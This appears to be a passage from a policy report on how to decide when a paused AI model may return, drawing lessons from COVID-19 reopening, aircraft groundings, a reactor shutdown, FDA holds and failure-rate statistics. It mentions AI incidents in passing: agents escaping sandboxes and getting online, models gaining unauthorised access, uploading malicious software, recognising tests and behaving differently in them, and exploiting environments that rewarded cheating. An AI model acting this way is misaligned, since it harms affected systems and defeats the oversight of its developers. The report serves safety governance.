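Tsai and colleagues compared the trend in *R* during the eight weeks before each state first eased its restrictions with the trend afterwards. They estimated *R* mainly from deaths, because states differed in how much they tested. Average *R* fell from 1.44 to 0.75 before easing, then rose to 1.16 over the next eight weeks. Ten rounds of infection would shrink an outbreak to about 6% of its original size at an *R* of 0.75, but more than quadruple it at 1.16. Eight weeks after easing, only nine jurisdictions still had an *R* below 1.

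The reversal occurred regardless of which type of restriction a state eased first. *State-level needs for social distancing and contact tracing to contain COVID-19* used a separate model and found similar results, estimating that by 22 July, 42 states and the District of Columbia each had at least a 75% probability of an *R* above 1.

The trend in COVID-19 hospitalizations matters more than a simple before-and-after comparison, because it turned upwards after states reopened even though the average was lower than before. *US Trends in COVID-19–Associated Hospitalization and Mortality Rates*, which covered 47 states, found that an average of about 26 people per 100,000 were in hospital with COVID-19 before reopening and 13 afterwards. Those averages alone could make reopening look harmless. CIDRAP's *COVID hospital cases rose after states reopened in 2020, data show* gives the study's estimate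 as 5,319 more hospital patients each day, and reports that the rise in deaths came more than a month later.

Easing the rules probably contributed to the increase, but this evidence does not prove that it caused all of it. Every state eased its restrictions, so there was no comparison group, and the study cannot separate the effect of the legal change from that of people's changing habits. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that a movement against restrictions could have both pushed a governor to reopen and led people to stop taking precautions. They argue that this could not easily explain everything, because states eased on many different dates and most saw a similar reversal.

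It is even harder to tell whether the criteria would have helped. *Effects of Varying Approaches to Lifting COVID-19 Pandemic Restrictions*, a preprint, concluded that states following the federal criteria had fewer cases, hospitalisations and deaths, with a 50-fold reduction in daily new cases for states that complied in phase one. The study adjusted for population density and mask rules, but an effect that large probably also reflects other differences between cautious states and the rest.

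Tsai and colleagues found that transmission grew faster after reopening in states with fewer than 5% of tests positive, or with an *R* below 0.9, than in other states. They suggest that people may have treated reopening as a sign that the danger had passed, while those who had lived through a severe outbreak stayed careful. An unusually low *R* also has more room to rise. The evidence that transmission increased after reopening is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these thresholds would have prevented the increase.

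### The cities of 1918

Markel, Lipman and colleagues, in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, reconstructed the measures that 43 cities took against a disease much deadlier than COVID-19. The most common combination, closing schools and banning public gatherings, lasted a median of four weeks. Deaths peaked twice in many cities, including 18 that the researchers name. They found no city that had a second peak while its first set of measures was still in force. Death rates typically rose after a city lifted its measures.

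Denver imposed extensive measures twice, and its deaths rose and fell twice. It ended with 631 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 500 across all 43 cities. St Louis also had two peaks but kept its total to 358, so a second peak did not always mean a high death toll. St Louis had acted early and kept schools closed and gatherings banned for about ten weeks each.

The timing of the second peaks is suggestive, but the historical record is imperfect. *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* argues that Chicago took its first substantial action 21 days later than Markel and colleagues recorded. Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, used an extended version of Markel and colleagues' data and found that the measures lowered the ratio of peak to average death rates but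 had a small and statistically insignificant effect on total deaths. Lifting measures early may therefore have affected the timing of deaths more than the total number.

### Measuring during a lockdown and during a pause

People still work in hospitals, buy food and share homes during a lockdown, so infections continue and officials can count them. A fully withdrawn AI model has no users, so it has no incidents. If the US Commerce Department had required two weeks without an incident before restoring Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could have complied by leaving the model offline. A persistence requirement based on incidents in use therefore provides no information during a full pause. The developer has to rely on tests or start by restoring the model to limited use, which produces a record.

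Some AI pauses leave the system partly in use. DeepSeek's existing users kept the app when South Korea blocked new downloads, and Cruise could still run cars with safety drivers. These cases are closer to a lockdown, but they share one of its weaknesses because the results come from a system still under restriction. Most US states had an *R* below 1 when they reopened, partly because their restrictions were holding it down.

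In 1919, Sydney's authorities closed schools and theatres and required masks in public places soon after the first influenza cases. According to *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza*, they lifted most measures on 1 March because infections had stayed low. Infections then rose exponentially, 20 people died over one weekend, and the authorities brought the measures back before the end of the month. The earlier low numbers were accurate, but they reflected how influenza spread with the measures in place.

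For AI, the relevance of a trial depends on which protections will remain after the restart. If a company tests a repaired assistant behind a classifier that it intends to keep, a month without failures is relevant to what the public will experience. If the company also limits the trial to its own engineers, the result is much less informative about what will happen when strangers make unusual requests or try to defeat the classifier. A reviewer should therefore ask which restrictions were in force during the trial and which of them will end.

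### How long does an AI failure take to appear?

Health officials could base a waiting period on COVID-19's incubation period, but AI failures have no comparable interval. Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards two days after its release, whereas Anthropic did not find out until August that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a real system in January.

The delay includes the time before a user triggers a fault and the time the developer then takes to notice the failure. The first depends on how many people use the system and how varied their tasks are. An assistant that mishandles an unusual arrangement of folders might do so within an hour of returning to a million users, but never during a month-long trial with 50. The amount of use is therefore a better measure than the number of days, and statistics can help determine how much failure-free use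 is enough.

A developer has more control over the second part. It could stage harmless versions of known failures, measure how quickly its monitors and staff respond, and make the waiting period longer than the slowest response. Better monitoring would then justify a shorter wait. WHO's question about detection served a similar purpose, because a country that reported cases within a day could respond sooner to a resurgence.

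Monitoring also must not become less thorough during the waiting period. WHO warned that officials could interpret trends only if testing had not changed. Similarly, reported AI failures would fall if a company reviewed fewer transcripts or made it harder for customers to complain, even if the model had not improved.

Even a well-chosen waiting period may give less warning for AI than for a disease. An epidemic usually grows from a small number of cases, so officials who spot it early can still reduce the harm. An AI model with no recorded incidents can cause serious damage the first time it fails, for example by uploading malicious software that others install.

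### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a virus, an AI model may behave differently when it is being measured, because it may notice an unrealistic file or an implausible task and conclude that it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulated version of its 2026 incidents, for instance, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

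That result could make the models look more dangerous than they would be in real use. A model might instead look safer than it is, because it recognises tests and behaves well in them, then misbehaves with the public. That error is more worrying when deciding whether to restart deployment. A model can also fail to treat a real environment as real, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it uploaded malicious software.

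Running the same tests for longer does not solve this problem, because a model that recognises a test on the first day and behaves unusually well may do the same for the next 13 days. If a limited return has produced records of the model's ordinary work, reviewers would learn more by comparing those records with its behaviour in tests.

The comparison with COVID-19 holds better for human behavior than for the virus itself. If Tsai and colleagues are right that residents relaxed when their state reopened, then the decision to ease restrictions changed the conditions that had justified it. Redeploying an AI model could have a similar effect. Users may trust it with riskier tasks because the company has declared it safe, and attackers may try harder to break a safeguard that the company has just advertised.

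### Is it still the same system?

Officials who watched infections for two weeks could reasonably assume that the virus had changed little in that time, but an AI developer uses a pause to change the system. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, and OpenAI retrained its long-horizon model and added a monitor. Results from before such changes may no longer apply, especially if the developer has altered the model's weights, since retraining can affect behaviour unrelated to the original fault.

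A clean record should therefore apply to a specific version of the model and its safeguards. But if every small update restarted a 30-day trial, a company that updates its product each week could never finish it, and if no update did, the trial could end with a system that nobody had tested for more than a day. The company could avoid disputes by listing in advance which changes restart the trial, such as new weights or a looser classifier.

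### What carries over

Two weeks was a reasonable minimum wait for COVID-19 because of how the disease developed and how officials detected it. That number has no special significance for AI, but the method behind it, working out how long a failure could stay hidden and then waiting longer than that, also applies to AI.

The COVID-19 criteria covered the ability to handle a relapse as well as the size of the threat. Hospitals needed spare capacity because infections might rise again even if officials had judged the trend correctly. AI criteria could likewise require a developer to show that its staff can quickly stop a model that misbehaves after deployment resumes. A realistic drill in August 2026 might have shown how slow OpenAI's staff would be to stop the run that got online in September.

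Publishing the criteria let outsiders see which states were ignoring them, but it did not make governors wait to reopen. AP and the groups behind the state tracker could compare each state's figures with the federal guidelines while reopening was still under way. Outsiders could not do this for OpenAI's restarts, because the company never published the results it required.

*The Pandemic Policy U-Turn (2021)* examined what influenced when US states eased their COVID-19 restrictions. The study tracked five types of restriction across all 50 states from 16 April to 6 July 2020 and adjusted for differences such as population density. States where the trend in confirmed cases was improving eased only about two days earlier than states where it was getting worse, although the White House had made this trend one of its criteria for easing. Republican governors eased about nine days earlier than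 Democratic ones. Lower death rates brought easing forward by about ten days, even though deaths were not among the federal criteria.

These are associations, and they do not show any particular governor's motives. But the political pressure was plain. The day after the White House published its guidelines, Trump tweeted support for armed groups protesting against restrictions in several Democratic-led states. Governors could respond to that pressure because the guidelines left the decision to them and set no penalty for easing restrictions early.

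An AI company faces commercial rather than political pressure. If the chief executive can set aside the company's published criteria, those criteria may have as little influence as the trend in COVID-19 cases had on governors. An outside reviewer with the power to refuse a restart would be harder to ignore, though a government reviewer might face political pressure.

The people burdened by a pause are also not always those at risk when it ends. *The Pandemic Policy U-Turn* found that states with larger Black populations eased restrictions almost a week earlier than those with smaller ones, all else equal, even though Black Americans were more likely to catch COVID-19 and die from it. With AI, the people at risk may not be customers. The owners of the 15 systems that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package had no part in Anthropic's evaluations, and nobody asked them whether the evaluations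 should restart.

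## How are grounded aircraft, halted drug trials and closed reactors cleared to restart, and does it carry over to AI?

Regulators of aircraft, drug trials and nuclear reactors often decide when a product or plant may restart, and they can make its operator wait. Nobody had that power over US governors, who could therefore reopen their states early in 2020. Regulators accept evidence either that the operator has found and removed the cause of a failure, or that something now contains the effects if the failure happens again. AI developers often have to rely on containment because they cannot always trace a model's behaviour to a cause. Boeing's 787 returned to service on the basis of containment in 2013, and that restart was defensible, but for reasons that apply to only some AI pauses.

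### Removing the cause: the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor had and mounted them higher and farther forward. This made the controls feel too light in some unusual manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moves part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft meets the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. On 29 October 2018, false readings from the sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

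The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, at first let the aircraft keep flying. On 7 November it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the tail began moving when it shouldn't, and then told Boeing to work on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, once satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link between the accidents.

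The FAA (2020) identified seven problems that Boeing and the airlines had to address:

| Problem | Required change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | MCAS uses two sensors and ignores readings that differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could push the nose down again and again | Only one push each time the angle becomes too steep |
| Repeated pushes could overpower the pilot's controls | A limit that always leaves the pilot enough control of the nose |
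| Crews could not manage the failure and the many warnings it set off | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
| A warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display | The warning works on every aircraft |
| A very rare computer fault could also move the tail, and pilots would have had to respond in time | A monitor that detects and shuts down erroneous commands |
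| A repairer had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor without noticing | A final independent check after repairs, and a test of both sensors on every aircraft before its return |

Boeing also had to separate some of the wiring that controls the tail.

The second sensor and the better repair checks come closest to removing the cause. The limits on MCAS contain the problem by keeping the aircraft controllable even if the software activates by mistake. The FAA wanted both kinds of fix, although it knew far more about the cause of the crashes than AI developers usually know about the cause of a failure. The computer fault in the table played no part in either crash, and Boeing and the FAA found it only because they reviewed the whole system.

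The FAA proposed the changes on 6 August 2020, considered comments, and made the changes mandatory on 18 November, according to the Federal Register (2020). It lifted the grounding the same day, about 20 months after imposing it. But each aircraft had to stay on the ground until its owner had completed the work, and US airline pilots had to take the special training before flying one. The FAA also kept responsibility for inspecting every newly built 737 MAX in person and approving each US airline's training programme (FAA, 2020).

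The FAA normally lets approved Boeing employees make many certification findings on its behalf, but it made all the findings on the MCAS changes itself. Its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, and a board of experts who had not worked on the original certification examined Boeing's proposals separately. The cause of the crashes was well understood when the FAA let the aircraft fly again, but the investigation into the Ethiopian crash was still open.

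The decision applied only to the United States, because each country decides when the aircraft on its own register may fly. Boeing gave regulators elsewhere the same data. Officials and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union also jointly tested the changes and the training in London. Canada and the EU cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and China did so in December 2021. This gave each country a second opinion without making Boeing produce new evidence for every regulator. An AI developer that serves one model worldwide could use a similar arrangement.

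### When the company is part of the cause: Davis-Besse

In March 2002 the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company found that acid had eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid of its reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. Before it could restart the reactor, FirstEnergy had to replace the lid and correct whatever had kept the plant's managers from noticing the damage sooner.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took the plant out of its normal oversight. According to the NRC's *EA-03-214*, the commission set up a special panel on 29 April 2002 to oversee the shutdown and verify that FirstEnergy was operating safely. The NRC says the panel included engineers, a risk analyst and the NRC inspector based at the plant. On 16 August the panel issued a checklist of issues that FirstEnergy had to resolve before the NRC would consider a restart.

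The checklist came almost 19 months before the decision, so FirstEnergy did not have to guess what would satisfy its regulator, unlike Anthropic, which may have had to guess in June 2026. FirstEnergy's own plan separated the work it had to finish before the restart from longer-term work to keep the problems from returning.

The plan included an independent evaluation of safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously an organisation takes safety. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates reported the results in *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). Nobody has a specification for a workforce's attitudes like the one engineers use to check the thickness of a steel lid, and employees who know that a restart depends on their answers have a reason to give reassuring ones.

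The NRC dealt with this partly by continuing to check after the restart. On 26 February 2004, the panel's chairman reported in *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Grobe, 2004) that NRC staff had completed the work needed to resolve the checklist. He recommended approving the restart and, separately, issuing a binding order that required outside assessments every year for five years, including of safety culture.

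FirstEnergy had argued its case for restarting at a public meeting two weeks before Grobe's recommendation. The regional administrator, a more senior official, then removed the restriction on 8 March, according to NRC's *Morning Report for March 9, 2004*. The people who had supervised the repairs therefore made the recommendation but not the decision. NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2004* lists further public meetings about the plant's performance until December.

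This case has a parallel in AI. OpenAI missed warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments. A better sandbox does not correct either failure. Neither company is known to have made restarting conditional on an outside review of how its staff handle warnings.

### Containing the effects: the 787

On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its battery failed in flight. No passengers or crew were hurt in the Boston failure, and the FAA said the same of the one over Japan.

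Boeing had expected battery cells to vent smoke or gas about once in 10 million flight hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) reports that the 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. If Boeing's rate had been right and failures were independent, the expected number of failures in that time would have been λ = 0.0052, and the chance of two or more would have been 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ), or about 1 in 74,000.

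The estimate was wrong because it relied on a different product. The battery's manufacturer knew of no failures among the roughly 14,000 similar industrial cells it had in service, but it had not analysed whether airlines would use the new cells in similar conditions. Boeing also relied on a 2006 test in which engineers drove a nail into one cell of a preproduction battery. The neighbouring cells heated up but did not vent, so Boeing concluded that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to the others, but in Boston it spread to all of them.

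On 16 January the FAA ordered US operators to modify the 787's battery system, or take other action it approved, before flying again. Nobody yet knew what modification would be enough. On 12 March the FAA approved Boeing's plan for certifying a new design, including the required tests, and on 19 April it approved the design itself. A directive that took effect on 26 April, 100 days after the grounding, allowed airlines to resume flights. AINonline (2014) reported that Ethiopian Airlines flew a 787 the next day.

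Boeing still didn't know what had caused the short circuits. It had narrowed the possibilities to four or five and changed the design to address each of them, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Lessons Learned from the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013), the record of a hearing held after flights resumed. The directive required three layers of protection:

1. Better insulation, a narrower voltage range and stricter manufacturing tests made it less likely that a cell would fail.
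2. More insulation between the cells made it less likely that one failure would spread.
3. A sealed steel enclosure contained any fire, and a duct carried the gases out of the aircraft.

The first layer was meant to remove the cause, but the other two would work whichever suspected cause was the real one. In *The Certification of the Boeing 787 Aircraft and the Lessons Learned*, her testimony as the FAA's head of aviation safety, Gilligan (2013) defended this approach by citing the earlier case of TWA Flight 800. A spark had ignited the plane's centre fuel tank, and investigators never learned what produced it. The solution was to make the tank's contents nonflammable, so that no spark could cause an explosion.

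The FAA required Boeing to complete about 20 tests of the new battery rather than accepting another estimate, and FAA employees watched most of them. Engineers found the January failures extremely difficult to reproduce and had to push the battery much harder than anyone had expected. The NTSB later recommended that manufacturers force a cell to overheat under the worst conditions and show that nothing hazardous escapes. It judged Boeing's tests of the redesigned battery consistent with that advice.

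A battery failure tested the design in January 2014, when a mechanic saw smoke coming from a parked Japan Airlines 787 at Narita airport. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found that one cell had overheated, so the first layer had failed within nine months of the restart. The second and third layers worked. The previous year's fire damage had affected all eight cells in each battery, but this time the other seven still held their charge and the area outside the enclosure was clean. The bureau could not establish why the cell had overheated. It asked Boeing to keep looking for the cause and to improve the battery further, but did not ask airlines to stop flying the 787.

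Boeing's case for containment allowed for another cell failure, so the smoke at Narita supported it. If Boeing had instead claimed to have removed the cause, the smoke would have disproved that claim, and regulators would have had good reason to ground the aircraft again. Narita was still only one event, and the aircraft was on the ground, so the bureau had to infer from the remaining voltage that the battery would have kept working in flight.

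Investigators never fully explained the 787 battery failures. Japan's safety board ended its inquiry into the 2013 emergency landing without finding a definite cause. The NTSB traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside a cell and found manufacturing defects that could cause one, but it published these findings 19 months after the 787 returned to service.

### What a drug company must answer

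The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial by imposing a clinical hold. The federal regulation *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (21 CFR 312.42) allows the agency to use a hold to delay a planned trial or suspend one under way. The sponsor, usually a drug company, may not recruit new patients into a suspended trial. Patients already taking the drug generally have to stop, unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

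A complete hold stops all clinical work under the sponsor's application, while a partial hold stops only some of it, such as one trial or the higher doses in a trial. The process for lifting a hold is the same for both, according to FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds*.

The FDA must give the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days of putting a drug trial on hold. The sponsor then prepares a complete response, which must address every deficiency in the FDA's letter. The FDA has 30 calendar days from receiving that response to lift or maintain the hold, and must give its reasons in writing. Congress wrote this deadline into law in 1997. Only a division director, or someone acting as one, may lift a hold.

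The sponsor of a halted trial can't restart it until the FDA says it may proceed, even if the FDA misses its deadline to respond. By contrast, an application to start a new trial takes effect automatically after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a hold, as FDA's *SOPP 8201* explains.

The FDA can also maintain a hold if the sponsor's response reveals a new problem. This protects patients, but it means the sponsor cannot treat the original letter as a final list of problems. The deadline at least requires the FDA to explain any addition promptly.

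A sponsor may be able to satisfy the FDA by either removing the cause of a problem or containing its effects. One of the FDA's examples of a deficiency is a plan to dose everyone at once with a product that could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. Staggering the doses would let doctors see a reaction in the first patient before they dosed the others, though it wouldn't make the reaction less likely in any one patient.

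This procedure carries over to AI more easily than the engineering does, because it requires no theory of why a system failed. The members of Congress who wrote to the Commerce Department about Anthropic's models in June 2026 asked for much the same things: criteria, a decision-maker and a timetable. The FDA's deadlines would be too slow for AI, though. A sponsor that replied the day it received the FDA's explanation could still wait up to 60 days from the start of the hold, while the whole dispute over Anthropic's models lasted 18 days.

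### Where the comparison with AI is weak

When the FAA cleared the 737 MAX, it approved a particular design, and Boeing could not change the relevant software without further approval. AI developers change their products within weeks, so an outside review can be outdated soon after reviewers finish it.

Thorough reviews also take a lot of work. Gilligan estimated, with some reluctance, that FAA staff had spent about 7,000 hours on the 787's battery. Matching that during OpenAI's 11-day training pause in September 2026 would have required about 80 outside reviewers working eight hours every day. METR and Redwood Research had sent OpenAI only two researchers that summer. To be both thorough and quick, an outside review would need a team that knew the developer's systems before the pause began.

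The difference in scientific understanding is more serious. Boeing did not know what had started the short circuits, but its engineers knew how heat spreads between cells and how much energy a battery can hold, so they could build an enclosure for the worst fire the battery could produce. AI developers have no comparable upper limit on what a model might do. Unlike a battery, an AI model can also search for weaknesses in its enclosure. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws when the company had them try to escape. A sandbox that held one model may not hold a more capable one.

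Developers can trace some failures. OpenAI found the gap in its network controls that let an agent get online, and Anthropic identified training environments that rewarded cheating. But developers often cannot explain why a model tried to use such a gap, or predict whether the same tendency will appear elsewhere.

Aviation's decades of operating experience are less of an advantage when the aircraft is new. The 787 had been in service for only 15 months, and Gilligan told Congress that the limited flight hours had made it harder to find the right fix. A popular AI model accumulates use much faster, but its record may not apply after an update. Boeing's reliance on industrial cells shows how misleading a record from a similar product can be.

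Regulators of aircraft, drugs and reactors can also refuse a restart, which METR could not do to Anthropic. Like AI companies, Boeing faced competition, since Airbus kept selling aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded. But Boeing could not respond by returning the plane to service early. An AI company that has paused voluntarily can resume early, and the pressure to do so grows with every release by a rival. Its pause may also do less good. Grounding the 737 MAX removed the danger from MCAS altogether, whereas withdrawing one AI model does little if a competitor offers a similar one with weaker safeguards.

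AI developers have some practical advantages. Airlines had to modify their aircraft one at a time, but a developer can simultaneously update every copy of a model that it hosts and withdraw it again within minutes. It can also keep a complete record of what a model did before a failure, whereas investigators of the 737 MAX crashes had to reconstruct events from flight recorders, satellite data and wreckage.

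### What made the 787 restart defensible?

The 787 case is a good argument against always requiring developers to know why a system failed before they restart it. That rule would have kept the 787 grounded long after engineers had found a way to protect its passengers. Anthropic's restart of its cyber evaluations and OpenAI's October restart both relied mainly on containment, so not knowing the cause does not by itself make either decision wrong.

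But the FAA had more than a general assurance that the battery was safer, because the steel enclosure would contain a fire whatever had started it. Cutting a training environment off from the internet has a similar advantage over a classifier trained on a known jailbreak, because it should work whether a model is trying to cheat, finish an ordinary task or attack someone.

The enclosure also worked without anyone having to react. The 737 MAX crashes gave the FAA reason to value this. Its first directive had relied on crews to follow a procedure, but the agency later required that safe flight not depend on how quickly they did so. OpenAI's safeguards would not have met that requirement in September, when staff took hours to stop the run.

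Boeing then made the battery fail on purpose to show that the protection worked. AI developers can test containment in a similar way, by instructing a capable model to break out and giving it plenty of time and computing power. The result is less certain than that of a battery test, because the model may not use its full ability or may miss a route that another model would find. The test is also out of date once the developer trains a more capable model.

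The aircraft could operate without the battery, which supplied backup power if some of the six generators failed, so a contained battery failure was tolerable. A contained failure is also tolerable in most research jobs, because a developer can shut them down and lose only some work. But if a hospital relies on a model, an automatic shutdown could itself harm patients.

Investigators in the United States and Japan kept looking for the cause after the FAA's approval, and Japan's regulator asked for a better battery even after the containment had succeeded. A company that restarts without an explanation should likewise keep looking for one and publish what it finds, because containment that has worked so far may be hiding a fault that is getting worse.

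These conditions are easiest to meet when a developer wants to resume training or testing inside a sealed environment, and harder to meet for public deployment. The 787's enclosure could block heat and smoke while the battery's cables carried power to the aircraft. A chatbot's harmful answers reach users in the same way as its useful ones, so a safeguard has to tell them apart and will sometimes make mistakes, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did. A developer that relies on containment to return a model to the public therefore has to show how often dangerous answers still get through and how much harm they could do.

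## How much better must the evidence be, and for how long?

Before a repaired system returns, someone must decide what failure rate is low enough and how many trials are needed to establish it. The standard for resuming should usually be stricter than the one that started the pause, mainly because the failure has made the system less trustworthy. The length of the wait should depend on how much people use the system in the meantime, not on the number of days.

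### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose a company restricts its coding assistant to a trial group whenever the assistant loses users' files too often. The company examines 100,000 sessions a week, whether or not the restriction is in force, and compares two rules. The first restricts access if there are more than 5 losses in a week and otherwise leaves it open. The second also restricts access above 5 losses but reopens it only when there are fewer than 2.

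| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One threshold | Open | Restricted | Open | Restricted | Open | Restricted | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Two thresholds | Open | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Open | Open |

The single threshold triggers three restrictions in six weeks, while the pair triggers one. The gap between the paired thresholds is called hysteresis, and Alaga and Schuett's two thresholds would create it.

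Much of the movement in such a series can be chance. If the assistant's true rate stayed at exactly 5 per 100,000, the weekly count would still be 5 or lower in about 62% of weeks, and under the single threshold the company would reopen access each time, even though the assistant had not improved. A count below 2 would occur in only about 4% of weeks, but with weekly checks, an unimproved assistant has about a one-in-three chance of at least one count that low over ten weeks. A strict level therefore works best with a requirement that the low count persist, because the chance that any two given weeks both fall below 2 is about 0.16%.

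Alaga and Schuett suggest another way to be stricter, which is to make the model pass a harder and more varied set of tests than the one it failed. A developer can still do this when a repair has changed what is worth measuring.

### Do unequal costs justify a stricter bar?

People can lose their data or their lives if a deployment restarts too early, whereas a late restart often mainly wastes money and causes inconvenience. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, bases a rule on this difference. Let *L* be the harm from deploying an unsafe system divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. The developer should deploy only if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/*L*. If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, those odds must be at most 1 to 100.

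This is a good argument for caution, but it gives only one threshold for both pausing and resuming. A risk too high for a restart is also too high for continued use, so unequal consequences are a reason to pause sooner as well as to resume later.

Restarting is harder because the failure has raised the odds that the system is unsafe. If those odds were 1 to 50 before the incident and are even afterwards, reaching 1 to 100 would have required evidence that halved them before the incident, but now requires evidence that cuts them a hundredfold. Kaur calculates how many clean trials each would take if an unsafe system fails once in 1,000 trials and an acceptable one fails half as often. Halving the odds takes 1,386 trials, and cutting them a hundredfold takes 9,204, nearly seven times as many.

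Pausing and resuming also disrupts customers, who have to find a substitute when they lose a product and undo that work when it returns. If the risk stays close to the limit, switching back and forth may do more harm than not switching. That is a reason to set the risk level for resuming below the level that triggers a pause. A developer can create this gap by tightening the condition for resuming, without tolerating more risk before it pauses.

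Lifting a pause should require less evidence where waiting is itself dangerous. If a hospital depends on the model, *L* might be 10 instead of 100, and a developer starting from even odds would need 4,602 clean trials under Kaur's assumptions.

A stricter standard also lengthens pauses, which may discourage companies from starting them. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. Suppose a pause costs a company $2 million a day, and the company expects to lose $50 million from claims and damage to its reputation if it leaves a faulty product running. It will pause if it expects to restart after ten days, at a cost of $20 million, but not if it expects to wait sixty days, at a cost of $120 million. The stricter standard would then leave users worse off, because the company would keep the faulty product running.

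This objection is strongest when the company alone decides whether to pause and can keep the failure to itself. It is much weaker when a regulator can order the pause, or when the company has committed to a trigger that leaves little to its judgement. Where pausing is voluntary, a moderately strict bar that companies accept may prevent more harm than a very strict one they avoid by never pausing.

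A company can meet a requirement of 30,000 clean sessions sooner by recruiting more testers, but it cannot shorten a required sixty-day wait.

### The rule of three

How many clean sessions are enough? Suppose each session independently fails with probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

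(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that a new kind of operation had no deaths or complications because none had occurred in their own series. They recommended it for series of more than 30 patients.

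Showing that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions therefore takes about 30,000 clean sessions. Kaur's exact figure is 29,956. How long that takes depends on how many people are using the system:

| Rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed | At 200 a day | At 2,000 a day | At 300,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | 1.5 days | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days | 15 days | 2.4 hours |
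| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years | 150 days | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 41 years | 4 years | 10 days |

In the hypothetical case of the coding assistant that deleted files outside its project folder, 200 volunteers completed 30 clean days at 2,000 sessions a day, or 60,000 sessions. That puts the upper bound on the fault rate at 1 in 20,000. With 300,000 public sessions a day, a fault at that rate would delete 15 people's files every day, more than the roughly ten people a day the shortcut fault would have affected. Even the stricter of the company's two rules could miss a fault as common as the one it happened to catch.

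The bound means that a system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It doesn't mean that the true rate is probably close to 3/*n*, and the rate may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds of this kind can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and advises using everything already known about the event. For an AI system returning from a pause, for example, a fully explained fault with a simple repair is a reason to accept a shorter record, while a series of failed repairs is a reason to demand a longer one.

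A rule can also allow a few failures if the sample is larger. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many runs are needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time. The number is 45 if no runs fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. By the same reasoning, a company that wanted to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would need about 47,000 sessions if one of them failed.

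But the company has to choose the rule in advance. If it plans to stop after 30,000 clean sessions, then continues to 47,000 because one session failed, it gives the assistant a second chance to pass. An assistant whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 would pass at one stage or the other about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that figure again.

An "anytime-valid" statistical bound holds at every point in a test simultaneously, so the tester can look at the results each day and stop whenever the bound is low enough. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), using such a bound increases the number of trials needed by only a small factor. The extra trials are worthwhile for a company under commercial pressure, whose staff will look at the results every day anyway.

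### What counts as use?

A persistence requirement for AI should specify an amount of use, because the number of sessions in a fixed period can vary widely. A two-week wait modelled on the COVID-19 criteria would cover 2,800 sessions at 200 a day, too few to rule out even a fault that occurs once in 1,000 sessions, but more than four million at 300,000 a day.

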